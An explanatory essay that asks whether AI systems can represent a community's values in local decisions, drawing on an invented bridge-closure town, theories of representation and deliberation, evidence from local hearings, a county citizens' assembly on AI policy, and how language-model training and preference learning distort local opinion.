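# Can an AI system represent a community's values in local deliberative decisions?

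## Representing a community in a local decision

Town councils, hospital ethics committees and citizens' assemblies make decisions on behalf of a particular community. In a citizens' assembly, residents usually chosen by lottery study a question and recommend an answer. Some public bodies now use AI to process what residents tell them. Fort Collins, Colorado, used it to work through more than 4,000 long responses about a contested land-use question, as Weinberg reports in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026). Researchers have also built software agents that try to vote as a particular citizen would. Whether any such system can represent a community's values depends on what representation involves and which task the system performs.

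Most of these systems run on large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers first train it on vast quantities of text to predict the next fragment of a passage. They then train it further to hold a conversation, summarise a document or follow instructions, as Lazar and Manuali explain in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024), a philosophical review of such projects. What a model can produce about a town comes from whatever text about that town or similar places was in its training data, and from what the user adds to the request.

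### An invented town and its bridge

A hypothetical town of 12,000 adults must decide whether to close an old bridge to cars. Half of them live in the centre, where most people want the closure. Commuters tend to oppose it. The farm families across the river all oppose it, because the bridge is their only route to their fields.

| Group | Adults | Support for closure | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
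| Centre residents | 6,000 (50%) | 80% | 4,800 | 1,200 |
| Commuters | 4,200 (35%) | 40% | 1,680 | 2,520 |
| Farm families | 1,800 (15%) | 0% | 0 | 1,800 |
| Whole town | 12,000 | 54% | 6,480 | 5,520 |

Average support for the closure is 54% (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0). A good opinion poll would give roughly the same figure for this town and for one where 54% of every group wanted the closure. To tell the two towns apart, a council needs to know the distribution of opinion, meaning who holds which view and in what numbers.

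The distribution still leaves out people's reasons. Suppose the farm families had a second bridge a mile upstream and opposed the closure because they disliked the detour. Every figure in the table would stay the same, yet most people would think the council owed them less. Knowing the reasons can also suggest options missing from the poll, such as a permit for farm vehicles. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) make the related complaint that polling gathers the opinions people already have, on questions and options that somebody else chose in advance.

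Even if the council had the full table and everyone's reasons, it would still have to decide whether the wishes of 6,480 people justify cutting 1,800 off from their land, and more polling can't settle that. Legitimacy, a decision's claim to be accepted even by those who voted against it, depends on how the town reached the decision as well as on what it decided. That includes whether the farm families could object openly and get an answer.

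A community's values are what its members think matters in a decision, including where they disagree, rather than the average opinion of people who resemble them. A community's plurality is the range of differing values and reasons within it, including reasons that only a few people hold. In the invented town, the farm families' claim that they need to reach their fields is part of the community's values, even though 85% of adults don't share their situation.

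### Preferences, interests and values

The poll in the invented town measures people's preferences among the available options, not their interests or values. The political theorist Iris Marion Young distinguishes interests from values in *Representação política, identidade e minorias* (2006), the Portuguese translation of a chapter from *Inclusion and Democracy*. For Young, an interest is whatever affects a person's prospects in life, or the means they need to reach their ends. Values, like principles and priorities, shape a person's judgement about which ends the public should pursue. Young adds perspective, the experience and understanding that people have because of their position in society.

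A farmer has an interest in crossing the bridge and may oppose its closure, even while valuing a quiet, safe town centre as the people who live there do. Some of the 1,200 centre residents who oppose the closure may do so because they think it wrong to cut off a neighbour's livelihood, even though they would gain from less traffic. Perspectives also differ, because the farm families know how often a tractor has to cross at harvest time, which a centre resident may never have noticed.

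Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers which of these an AI system should follow and finds problems with each. The preferences people reveal through their behaviour can be harmful to themselves or malicious towards others. They also adapt to hardship, so families whom a council has ignored for decades may ask for very little. If the system instead follows the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed, somebody has to correct what people actually want. Objective interests avoid some of these problems but leave open how to trade one person's interests against another's, which is the difficulty with the bridge. Gabriel favours principles anchored in values, but acknowledges that this raises the problem of whose values count and who gets to choose them.

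*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) favors values over preferences because values are what people really care about, whereas preferences depend on a person's current understanding of the options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of values but a poor substitute for them. If someone proposes the farm permit, many of the 5,520 opponents might switch sides without changing their values. A system that had learned only their answers about full closure would have little basis for predicting the switch.

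Simply asking people for their values may not be reliable. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cautions that values are not always stable or easy to elicit, and that work on AI seldom deals explicitly with the difference between values and preferences.

### What it takes to represent someone

Most discussions of political representation start from theorist Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Pitkin briefly defines representing as making present again. That definition covers several separate ideas, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the test that goes with each.

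Authorisation concerns how a representative came by the position, for instance through an election. It sets no standard of performance, so a councillor who won a fair vote is authorised however badly they then behave. Accountability concerns what happens afterwards. According to the encyclopedia, Jane Mansbridge noticed that the word covers both explaining what one did and being penalised for doing it badly. Resemblance, which Pitkin calls descriptive representation, is how accurately the representative mirrors the represented. Opinion polls rely on it, since a random sample is supposed to be the population in miniature. Pitkin also describes symbolic representation, which depends on whether people accept the representative as standing for them.

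Another kind of representation, called substantive representation, is acting in another's interest. Pitkin is wary of a view she finds in the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke, for whom interest has "an objective, impersonal, unattached reality". On that view, a sufficiently clever outsider could work out what is good for the farm families without asking them, and a program with the traffic counts and crop records might do it too. *Political Representation*, in the journal *Raisons politiques*, summarises Pitkin's own definition, which rules this out by requiring the representative to act in people's interest *and* in a manner responsive to their wishes.

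Suppose a language model reproduced the bridge table exactly and could also list each group's reasons. It would resemble the town very well, perhaps better than the council does, but nobody in the town would have authorised it, however accurate it was. Accuracy would not make it accountable either. If the farm families thought it had misstated their case, they could not vote it out, and it would lose nothing under any penalty they devised. The model could generate an explanation of its output on request, which looks a little like Mansbridge's first sense of accountability, but no office-holder would have to stand by that explanation.

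People can supply some of the accountability. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a set of guidelines for policymaking, states that a named person must be able to answer for any work to which a model contributed, and that nobody can transfer this responsibility to the model. In the invented town, that person might be the clerk who ran the analysis or the councillor who relied on it.

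Human representatives are not always authorised by the people they represent or accountable to them, so it would be unfair to hold a model to a stricter standard. Young observes that accountability is weaker than authorisation in most existing democracies, and often amounts to no more than the next election. Charities and lobby groups speak for people who never chose them, and members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lot. Still, institutions that want representatives to resemble a community usually look for people who can also answer questions. *IRB membership* (2020), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires the boards that review research to have at least five members. It also calls for a diversity of backgrounds and "sensitivity to such issues as community attitudes", so that others will respect the board's advice.

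Young also doubts that any single representative could speak as a whole constituency would, since a constituency has no single will to express. This doubt applies with some force to a model that returns one paragraph on behalf of 12,000 people. "The town favours closure" describes the average view but leaves out 5,520 residents. Young instead treats representation as a continuing relationship in which people authorise a representative, argue with one another, hold the representative to account and begin again. Theorists of legitimacy disagree about whether an accurate model could acquire standing in a similar way.

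### Six roles for an AI system

McKinney has identified eleven possible uses of AI in a citizens' assembly, from helping to set the agenda to drafting consensus statements, according to the paper *Agora* (2026). Lazar and Manuali sort the projects they reviewed into four functions. For a local decision, six roles are worth distinguishing, ordered by how much human activity each replaces: predicting residents' opinions, summarising them, combining them, mediating between residents, acting as a resident's delegate, and deciding. Evidence that a system performs one role well is only weak evidence that it would perform the next one well.

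When predictions replace part of a survey, the natural test is to compare them with residents' actual answers, both individually and in total. A model can do well on one comparison and badly on the other. A model that gave every resident the majority view of their group would be right about 9,120 of the 12,000 adults, or 76%, but would forecast a tie of 6,000 to 6,000 when actual support is 54%. A model that marked a random 54% of residents as supporters would get the total exactly right, but it would be right about individuals only half the time and would count about 970 members of farm families as in favour of losing their road.

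Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, ran both kinds of test with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between pairs of proposals drawn from 67 policies in the two main candidates' programmes, and Gudiño-Rosero trained six early or small language models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, on some of those choices. The models predicted individuals' remaining choices better than a rule that left-wing and right-wing voters always pick the proposals of the candidate on their own side. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of participants also gave a closer estimate of all participants' preferences than the sample alone. Neither result shows whether a model has grasped anybody's reasons, because both concern only predicted choices among written proposals. Gudiño-Rosero also notes that one can check a model of a single person against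 that person, whereas a model of a group has to combine differing viewpoints and keep the differences.

An AI system that summarises the letters replaces the official who reads them, so it should be tested on which details its summary keeps. For example, the test could check whether a councillor who read only the summary would learn that the bridge is the farm families' only route, or would just see a line about "concerns over access". A high score for predicting votes would not show whether the summary keeps such details.

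Lazar and Manuali point out that summarising views can become combining them, because a short enough summary turns many views into one. Combining views does the job of a vote count, or of a chair who drafts a position for everyone to sign. Anyone can repeat a vote count and get the same result, but a language model applies no explicit rule when it writes a consensus statement, and a second run may produce a different one. The evidence therefore has to include how stable the result is and whether a resident on the losing side could check it.

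An AI mediator drafts statements or summaries for people who take part themselves. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which writes consensus statements for groups. *Habermolt* (2026) reports that in a large British study, the machine's statements received higher preference ratings than those of human mediators. The same paper contrasts it with Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements and software groups the voters, so that the disagreement stays visible. The evidence for a mediator must come from the participants, and it should cover whether they liked the draft, whether the farm families found their objection in it, and whether anyone in the centre understood that objection better afterwards.

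*Habermolt* argues that human attention limits mediation, because people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It therefore moves to the next role, the AI delegate, which removes that limit by speaking or voting for one named person who is absent. Accuracy about that person matters a great deal, especially on questions they have never considered, and so does whether they agreed to the arrangement and can correct or withdraw the agent.

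People have long disagreed about whether representatives should be delegates, who do as their constituents wish, or trustees, who act in their constituents' best interests even against their present preferences. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) observes that researchers usually test AI representatives as delegates, by comparing them with people's survey answers, and argues for also considering the trustee role. Suppose an agent voted on a farmer's behalf to close the bridge, against the farmer's stated wishes but for the farmer's long-term good. It would fail the survey test but might succeed as a trustee, and it is hard to see who but the farmer could say which standard gave the right verdict.

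A system that decides replaces the council or the voters. No measurement of accuracy could be enough to justify that, since the full table and all the reasons still left the bridge question open. The relevant evidence would show who granted the system its authority, who answers for the outcome, and how the town could reverse it. Revel and Pénigaud would have communities use AI-made pictures of collective opinion for guidance and never as binding decisions, and Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions. A council can easily let a system decide by accident. If it adopts a one-page summary's recommendation of closure without reading the letters, it has handed over most of the decision while believing that it only saved reading time.

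## What deliberation and dissent contribute to a local decision

A council that decides from a one-page summary skips the stage where residents argue with one another and with the council. How much it loses depends on what those arguments contribute to the decision. In deliberation, people who share a decision exchange reasons, and each can change their mind. Dissent is open disagreement by someone with standing in the decision, which others must hear and answer. The two usually happen together, but deliberation can succeed by ending a disagreement, while dissent contributes as long as the disagreement lasts.

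### What deliberation is supposed to do

Suppose a farmer tells a council hearing in the invented town that the bridge is the only route to the fields. On Joshua Cohen's view, the council now owes the farmer a justification. Cohen's *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) describes a democracy that justifies its terms through "public argument and reasoning among equal citizens" (quoted in Peter, *Deliberative democracy*). In his ideal procedure, participants offer one another reasons, look for a conclusion everyone could accept, and vote if they can't find one. Jürgen Habermas's *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) sets a similar test, under which a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion.

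"Most people want the closure" isn't an adequate reason, because it would justify anything that most people wanted. To justify the closure, a councillor would have to cite something like accidents on the approach road and explain why a permit for farm vehicles wouldn't prevent them.

Lafont's *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?* describes a democratic ideal in which a decision must be good for the people it governs, and those people must themselves decide what is good for them. An official can't meet this ideal by working out alone what the farm families could accept, although the word "could" in both tests might seem to allow it.

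Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that discussion among varied people produces better answers. People who think alike get stuck at the same point, while someone who sees the problem differently can often help the group get past it. The farmer knows which weeks the tractors cross, parents in the centre know when children walk to school, and commuters know where the diverted traffic will go. Together they might design a closure that lifts at harvest time, an option no pollster had offered. Landemore draws partly on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which people all rank the possible solutions the same way and differ only in how they search for them. The model fits the question of how to slow the traffic much better than the question of whether quiet streets outweigh a family's access to its land.

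Deliberation may also change what people want, an idea Simone Chambers calls "a central tenet of all deliberative theory" (quoted in *Animal Rights and the Deliberative Turn in Democratic Theory*, 2019). James Fishkin built the deliberative poll around this idea, and South Korea adapted his method in 2017 for a decision on the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors. Organisers survey a random sample, give its members briefing papers, small-group discussions and experts to question, and then survey them again. Fishkin takes the second survey as a guide to what the public would think if it could consider the issue under good conditions.

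In the invented town, supporters of closure lead by 960. If the farmer's account changed the minds of 480 people, one in ten of the centre residents who favour closure, the town would be tied. We can't tell from the original poll whether that many people would switch. People can also change their minds because a confident speaker wore them down, so a shift in opinion isn't necessarily an improvement.

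### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

The farmer may persuade nobody to switch sides and still change how the town understands the choice. People who disagree about a choice can still agree on which considerations bear on it and how. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, call this meta-consensus. It can cover values, as when a centre resident who still wants closure accepts that access to farmland is a legitimate concern, or beliefs, as when both sides accept the same traffic count as credible. It can also cover preferences, meaning that people agree on what the options are and how they relate to each other.

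Whether a vote has a stable winner can depend on whether voters agree about how the options relate. Adding the farm permit to the ballot gives the town three options: leave the bridge open, close it except to permit holders, or close it to every vehicle. The invented rankings below fit the earlier poll, in which 6,480 people preferred closure to an open bridge.

| Adults | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
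|---|---|---|---|
| 5,520 | Open | Permit | Closed |
| 3,000 | Permit | Closed | Open |
| 3,480 | Closed | Open | Permit |

If the town votes on the options in pairs, the open bridge beats the permit by 9,000 to 3,000, the permit beats full closure by 8,520 to 3,480, and full closure beats the open bridge by 6,480 to 5,520. Each option loses to one of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the winner.

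The trouble comes from the 3,480 residents who put the permit last, perhaps because they think it unfair for the council to choose who may drive across. Suppose discussion persuades them that the question is how much traffic the bridge should carry. The permit then sits between the other two options, so people who want full closure rank it second. Without anyone changing their first choice, the permit now beats the open bridge by 6,480 to 5,520 and still beats full closure by 8,520 to 3,480.

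Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) argue in *The Ends of Deliberation* that authentic deliberation should produce meta-consensus and what they call inter-subjective rationality. Inter-subjective rationality roughly means that two people end up with similar preferences if and only if they see the considerations alike. Researchers later built a measure on this idea, the Deliberative Reason Index.

### What dissent does

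A resident who loses the vote may still have told the council something it didn't know. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) draws on the minutes of housing hearings in Massachusetts, where opponents described water in particular basements, yards and streets. A woman in Newburyport pointed out that Boyd Drive already flooded and that nobody had assessed the impact on existing homes. Opponents have a motive to look for such facts that a scheme's promoters mostly lack. Cuttner, Hubert and Montagnes model a developer facing local opposition and conclude that even an unrepresentative meeting can reveal enough about the opponents for the two sides to compromise efficiently.

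Dissent also pressures the majority to give reasons. A council can pass an unopposed motion without explaining it, but once the farmer has asked in public how the harvest will get out, the council has to either answer or be seen declining to.

A recorded objection is also useful after the decision. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, two theorists of deliberative democracy, describe its decisions as binding for now but open to challenge. A challenger needs a specific claim to point to. If the minutes record the farmer's prediction that the family would lose its second cut of hay after the closure, and not just "concerns over access", the council can check that prediction after the first summer.

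Finally, a farmer who has had a proper answer has some reason to accept the result and take part in the next decision. This benefit is the least certain, because an answer may seem dismissive and many residents never get one. People interviewed for the *Edmonds Community Engagement Assessment Report* (2025), about a city in Washington State, often felt that feedback from government was inconsistent or missing.

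Successful deliberation can make dissent harder. *The consensus paradox* (2010) describes a tension between two aims of deliberative theory, reasoned agreement and lively, continuing debate. If the town is proud of having agreed on the permit scheme, a farmer who comes back in October with a new problem may seem to be reopening a closed question.

### The case against calm argument and consensus

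Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that a demand for calm, general, reasoned speech favours people who already have status. Sanders drew on studies of American juries, in which men and better-off jurors tended to talk more. Sanders's alternative was testimony, in which people tell their own story without first having to show that it serves the common good. Young similarly wanted greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to count alongside argument. When a council is deciding about a bridge, a farmer who talks angrily about a grandparent's land may impress the council less than a consultant with slides, even if the farmer knows more about the bridge.

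The Massachusetts minutes give this worry some support. Many speakers cited their own training in law, engineering, architecture or real estate, and one Foxborough man had paid for a traffic study, which typically costs thousands of dollars.

Many deliberative democrats now concede that stories and heated rhetoric count as deliberation, provided the speaker doesn't coerce anyone and connects the experience to a point others can weigh. Facilitators can also divide speaking time fairly, but it is harder for them to get participants to treat one another as equally credible, so part of Sanders's objection still stands.

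Cohen answers the problem of power by making rough equality a condition of deliberation. *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (Crooked Timber, 2009) argues that gross inequalities undermine any confidence that joint reasoning will prevail, and that people won't submit to reasoning if they can easily walk away from its results. It gives the example of a firm that can move its investment elsewhere and so needn't take a discussion of labour standards seriously. In the invented town, a large employer that threatened to leave if the bridge closed would be in the same position. This reply protects the theory but limits where it applies, since plenty of real towns don't meet the condition.

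In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), Chantal Mouffe objects to consensus itself. She argues that every settlement excludes somebody, and that presenting it as the outcome of reason hides the exclusion and makes further opposition look irrational. For example, everyone in the town could sign a statement in favour of "safe, accessible streets" while the farm families lose their road. Mouffe would rather have opponents face each other openly as adversaries, each with a right to fight for their position.

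Meta-consensus partly answers this objection because it leaves people free to disagree about the choice. But the permit vote shows that it can also hide a conflict. The cycle disappeared only because 3,480 people stopped treating the permit as unfair and started treating it as a halfway point. If their complaint was justified, the town got a stable result by overlooking it. Dryzek and Niemeyer warn that the content of a meta-consensus, and how people arrived at it, need close attention.

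### Who speaks at local hearings

Most towns deliberate very differently from how these theorists describe. Einstein and colleagues collected comments that residents made at planning and zoning board meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston between 2015 and 2017, on proposals to build more than one home. They matched 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers to the state's voter file.

| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
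|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 |
| Women | 43.3% | 51.3% |
| Years registered at current address | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Share of elections voted in | 50.2% | 27.2% |

The voter file doesn't show who owns a home, so the researchers checked property records for the 85 people who spoke in one town, Arlington. Renters made up 39% of the town and 22% of the speakers.

Of all the comments, 63% opposed the proposed housing and 14.6% supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters across the same places voted to keep a state law that helps developers build affordable homes. The gap in support of about 40 percentage points can't all come from who turned up, because people who support housing in general often oppose a particular building near them, as Einstein and colleagues argue. Even so, a board that treated its hearings as a measure of local opinion would probably have been badly misled.

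Giving more weight to younger speakers or to women wouldn't have corrected the imbalance in opinion, since age and sex did not predict who opposed a project. Einstein and colleagues think the imbalance arises because a new building visibly burdens its neighbours, while its benefits are small and shared by many people, some of whom don't live in the town yet. The bridge creates the same incentives. Farm families would fill the hall, while few of the 6,480 supporters would give up an evening for slightly quieter streets. The council would misjudge how many people were on each side, though it would still get a fairly good idea of who stood to lose most.

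Moving the meetings online doesn't seem to help much. *Still Muted* (Einstein, Glick and colleagues, 2021) examined video meetings in the same region between March and September 2020. Of the people who spoke, 61% opposed new housing and 13% supported it, and the share of homeowners was 25 percentage points higher than among voters generally. The pandemic may have kept away renters and parents who would otherwise have joined, so these results may understate how much online meetings can help.

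Hearings like these are the usual baseline for judging an AI system. Even a perfect summary of the Massachusetts comments would pass their skew on to the board. Fair criticism of an AI system for missing renters' views would also take into account that hearings miss many of them.

### An assembly in Snohomish County

Citizens' assemblies try to fix the problem of who turns up. In 2026 Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held one on how the county government should use AI. The county council had voted 3–1 the previous July to use the process, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). The following month, reporters revealed how freely nearby city officials were using ChatGPT, which raised questions about transparency. Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, ran the assembly with money from five foundations.

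Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters to random addresses and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. It drew 40 people from those who replied, matching the county on age, gender, race and ethnicity, and geography. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 of them came on the first day and 29 stayed to the end. The article was written in partnership with a company whose chief executive addressed the assembly. Each participant received $500 for about 40 hours over three weekends in May and June, and the organisers provided childcare.

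The lottery chose only among people willing to give up three weekends, and the demographic match doesn't guarantee that members' opinions about AI were representative. Still, the assembly brought in people hearings tend to miss, including some who had never taken part in local government. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes a police officer in training, a social worker and a retired engineer among them.

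On the first weekend, members questioned experts and reviewed a list of AI tools the county already used. The list included software that helps 911 operators decide what to ask, which alarmed several members. On the second weekend, they acted out scenes, such as a caller trying to explain a heart attack to an automated operator that could not understand, and then drafted proposals and commented on one another's drafts. Members also worked in pairs before speaking to larger groups, a practical response to the problem Sanders described. On the last weekend, they edited the proposals and voted anonymously by phone.

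Thirty-five proposals received the 80% support needed to pass. They call for the county to tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system, leave final decisions to humans, have an employee check any algorithmic outcome that harms a resident, and set up an oversight board that includes members of the public. The proposal that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to the problem passed unanimously. The final report also included proposals with between 50% and 80% support, labeled "broad support". KNKX counts several dozen of these, but Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, reports just over 50 proposals in total, which would leave far fewer in the "broad support" group.

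With 29 people voting, a proposal needed 24 votes to reach 80%. A proposal that AI should be a tool for employees, and not a way to replace a whole department, got 23 votes (79%), one too few. A high threshold protects minorities from recommendations they dislike, but it also favours whatever happens without a recommendation, which here leaves the county free to replace departments. In the invented town, the same rule would block the closure and keep the bridge open, because 54% support is well below 80%. If the proposal were instead to keep the bridge open, the rule would block that too.

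At least two members said their views had changed. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to "basically just stop everything" and came to see uses for AI in translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer, began to think more about AI's social effects. These are individual recollections and can't show how much the views of the group as a whole changed.

Dissent was harder to accommodate. Jessica Rhodes said that facilitators kept steering members away from the environmental harm of data centres because it lay outside the question set for the assembly. The objection made it into the report, as an appendix, only because Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations in their spare time and pressed the organisers to include them. Members also complained that they never heard from county staff, who would have to follow the new rules. The county executive had kept staff away to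 protect the assembly's independence.

The members were due to present their report to the county council on 8 July, and *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported the council's recognition of it the following week. The original plan, as The Herald had described it, went further and included an expected response setting out which proposals the council would adopt, which it would not, and why. Councilmember Jared Mead said the council probably couldn't adopt every proposal but that it would be a disappointment to "file them away". *Assembling in the Age of AI*, New America's announcement of a November public discussion with Mead and others, lists the 35 approved recommendations as the assembly's achievement and mentions no resulting law.

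### Why good recommendations go unused

*What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy* (Leighninger, 2026), an article published by the same league that organised the Snohomish assembly, reports that technically excellent processes often produce thoughtful recommendations that are not acted on. Leighninger finds more follow-through where officials commit beforehand, for instance to vote on the recommendations or to reply in public by a set date. Snohomish had a resolution of support and an expected response, which is weaker than a promise to vote.

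Elected officials answer to the whole electorate, and 29 people in a county of more than 870,000 can't put much pressure on them unless many other residents have followed the process. Delay can also undo an assembly's work. The assembly may finish in months while the official decision takes years, and by then public interest has faded. Leighninger proposes making deliberation a regular part of government, as Oregon does with its Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a panel of residents studies a ballot measure for other voters. Research on the Oregon review found that just knowing about the panels changed voters' sense of their own political influence.

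A more accurate account of residents' views would not remove any of these obstacles. If the hypothetical council had never promised to respond to the farm families, it could ignore even an excellent report.

### What any substitute would have to do

Anything that replaced part of this process, whether an AI system or a new kind of meeting, would have to perform these functions or leave them to people who can:

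- Give the people bound by a decision reasons for it that they could accept.
- Bring in local facts and experience that the decision-makers lack, including from residents who don't attend meetings.
- Let residents hear one another's reasons and change their minds.
- Establish which considerations and options matter, without hiding the disagreement that remains.
- Put objections from people with a stake in the decision to someone who has to answer them.
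- Record those objections precisely enough for the council to return to them later.
- Give the losing side a reason to keep taking part.
- Connect the result to a body that has promised to respond.

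## Checking what a general model says about a particular community

Asking a chatbot is the cheapest substitute for a hearing, and a clerk in the invented town could do it in three ways. First, the clerk could ask whether a town should close an old bridge to cars. This would produce a default answer, which is the answer a model gives to a question of value when nobody has told it whose view they want. Second, the clerk could ask for a forecast of how many residents favour closure. Third, the clerk could write a persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as a person with stated traits, such as a 58-year-old farmer. Repeating the prompt with different traits would produce a simulated survey, a method researchers call silicon sampling.

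Each of these requests gives the model little more than a place name and a few traits. The rest of the answer comes from training, and each stage of training can make it less representative of local opinion.

### From text to a default answer

Language models are first trained on text, and some people write far more of it than others. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) compared four models' predictions with survey results from 125 countries. The predictions were worse in countries where fewer people use the internet, and internet use accounted for 8% to 24% of the variation in error, depending on the model.

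A small town in a well-connected country can have the same problem. Its online record may amount to a local newspaper, a few discussion threads and the council's minutes. The minutes Einstein and colleagues collected around Boston contain mostly objections to housing, so a model that learned about housing from them would have little evidence that most local voters backed the state's affordable housing law.

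Words can also lose their local meaning. Zaghouani (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, calls this concept collapse and gives the example of *demokaraasi*, a word used by Wolof speakers in Senegal. It has more to do with solidarity and collective security than with choosing between candidates, which is what "democracy" suggests in most English text. Zaghouani offers an argument but no new measurements. The same thing could happen in a small town. To the farm families, "access" might mean a right of way that their grandparents negotiated, while in most writing about town centres it means parking or step-free entrances.

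A model is first trained to match how often each continuation appears in the text, which can differ a lot from how many people hold each view. Suppose 2% of the 6,480 people who support closing the bridge post one comment each, and 5% of the 5,520 opponents post two each. That makes about 130 comments in favour and 552 against. A model that learned this record perfectly would put support at 19%, when it is 54%. If supporters commented more than opponents, the model would overestimate support instead, and you couldn't tell from the comments alone which had happened.

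A single reply leaves out still more of the town's views. Even if the comments matched those views exactly, a chatbot that always gave the most likely answer would recommend closure every time.

### How preference training merges raters

Developers then typically show people pairs of replies and ask which is better. They use the choices to build a reward model, which scores each reply, and train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. The usual formula for the chance that a rater picks reply A over reply B is exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))), where u is the score. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and rises as A's score increases relative to B's.

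A reward model gives each reply one score, regardless of who is rating it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, including the rater's identity. The paper proves that, with hidden context, the fitted scores rank replies by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

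Suppose raters see three replies to a question about an old bridge. Reply A recommends closing it, B recommends closing it except to permit holders, and C recommends leaving it open. Sixty percent of the raters rank the replies A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Points from each of the 60% | Points from each of the 40% | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: close | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
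| B: close with permits | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C: leave open | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

B wins, although 60% of the raters prefer A to B. Under the best-fitting scores, a rater would choose A over B only about 42% of the time. Without C, A would have won by 60% to 40%, so the result depends partly on which replies the developers compared. The 60% could also have made A win by falsely ranking B last, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

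Here the rule happens to favour a compromise that many people would find sensible, but it can also leave a minority badly off. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. To use invented numbers, if 80% of students each lost 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% each gained 20 units, students would gain 3.2 units on average (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1), yet replies that include it would lose 80% of the comparisons. A comparison records which reply a person prefers but not how much it matters to them, which would be a problem for the farm families too.

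The problem doesn't arise if people's disagreements scatter around the average independently and in the same way for every reply, because the scores then rank the replies as average benefit would. That condition may roughly hold when raters differ over tone or length, but it is unlikely to hold when one reply deprives a particular group of its livelihood. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone.

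The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any reply any score, so a real chatbot may not follow the rule exactly. Developers can train a reward model to give a range of scores for each reply, which shows where raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of their method, the replies accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when the two sets were separate, but only 53% when the researchers mixed them. A developer could treat such a drop as a warning that a single score would obscure disagreement between raters.

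The conflict would still be among raters, who are unlikely to include many of the town's farm families. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback most closely matched wealthier, educated and politically liberal Americans, according to the literature review in Wang (2026), *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*. Those models are long out of date, so the finding is a poor guide to how a current model leans.

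### Why the right demographic mix isn't enough

One remedy is to ask the model about each group separately and weight the answers by each group's share of the town's population. Suppose the model's estimates of national opinion are exactly right, and that across the country 70% of people who live in town centres, 50% of commuters and 45% of farm families support closing old bridges to cars.

| Group | Share of town | National support | Local support | Error in points |
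|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre residents | 50% | 70% | 80% | −10 |
| Commuters | 35% | 50% | 40% | +10 |
| Farm families | 15% | 45% | 0% | +45 |
| Whole town | 100% | 59% | 54% | +5 |

The weighted forecast is 59% (0.50 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.45), only 5 points too high, an error that would look respectable in an opinion poll. But it counts 810 members of farm families as supporters when none of them are, and the total is close partly because the model underestimates support in the centre.

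Weighting corrects for having the wrong mix of people, but it assumes that farmers here think like farmers elsewhere. That assumption fails because most farmers elsewhere don't depend on this bridge. Giving a model each farmer's age, income, religion and party wouldn't help much, because those traits don't show where the farmer's fields are.

Statisticians had to work with sparse local data long before language models existed. Their dominant method for estimating opinion in small areas is multilevel regression with poststratification, or MrP. It starts with a survey in which real people from many areas have answered the question. The regression estimates how answers vary by area and by traits such as age and occupation. The fewer respondents an area has, the more the method pulls its estimate towards the pattern elsewhere. Poststratification then weights the estimate for each type of person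 by how many such people live in the area.

As a simplified example, suppose MrP gives the national figure for farm families, 45% support for closure, as much weight as 20 local answers. With no answers from local farm families, the estimate stays at 45%. If 20 of them reply and all oppose closure, it falls to 22.5%, and after 180 such replies it falls to 4.5%. MrP would make the same error as the table if nobody across the river had answered, but each reply would bring its estimate closer to the truth.

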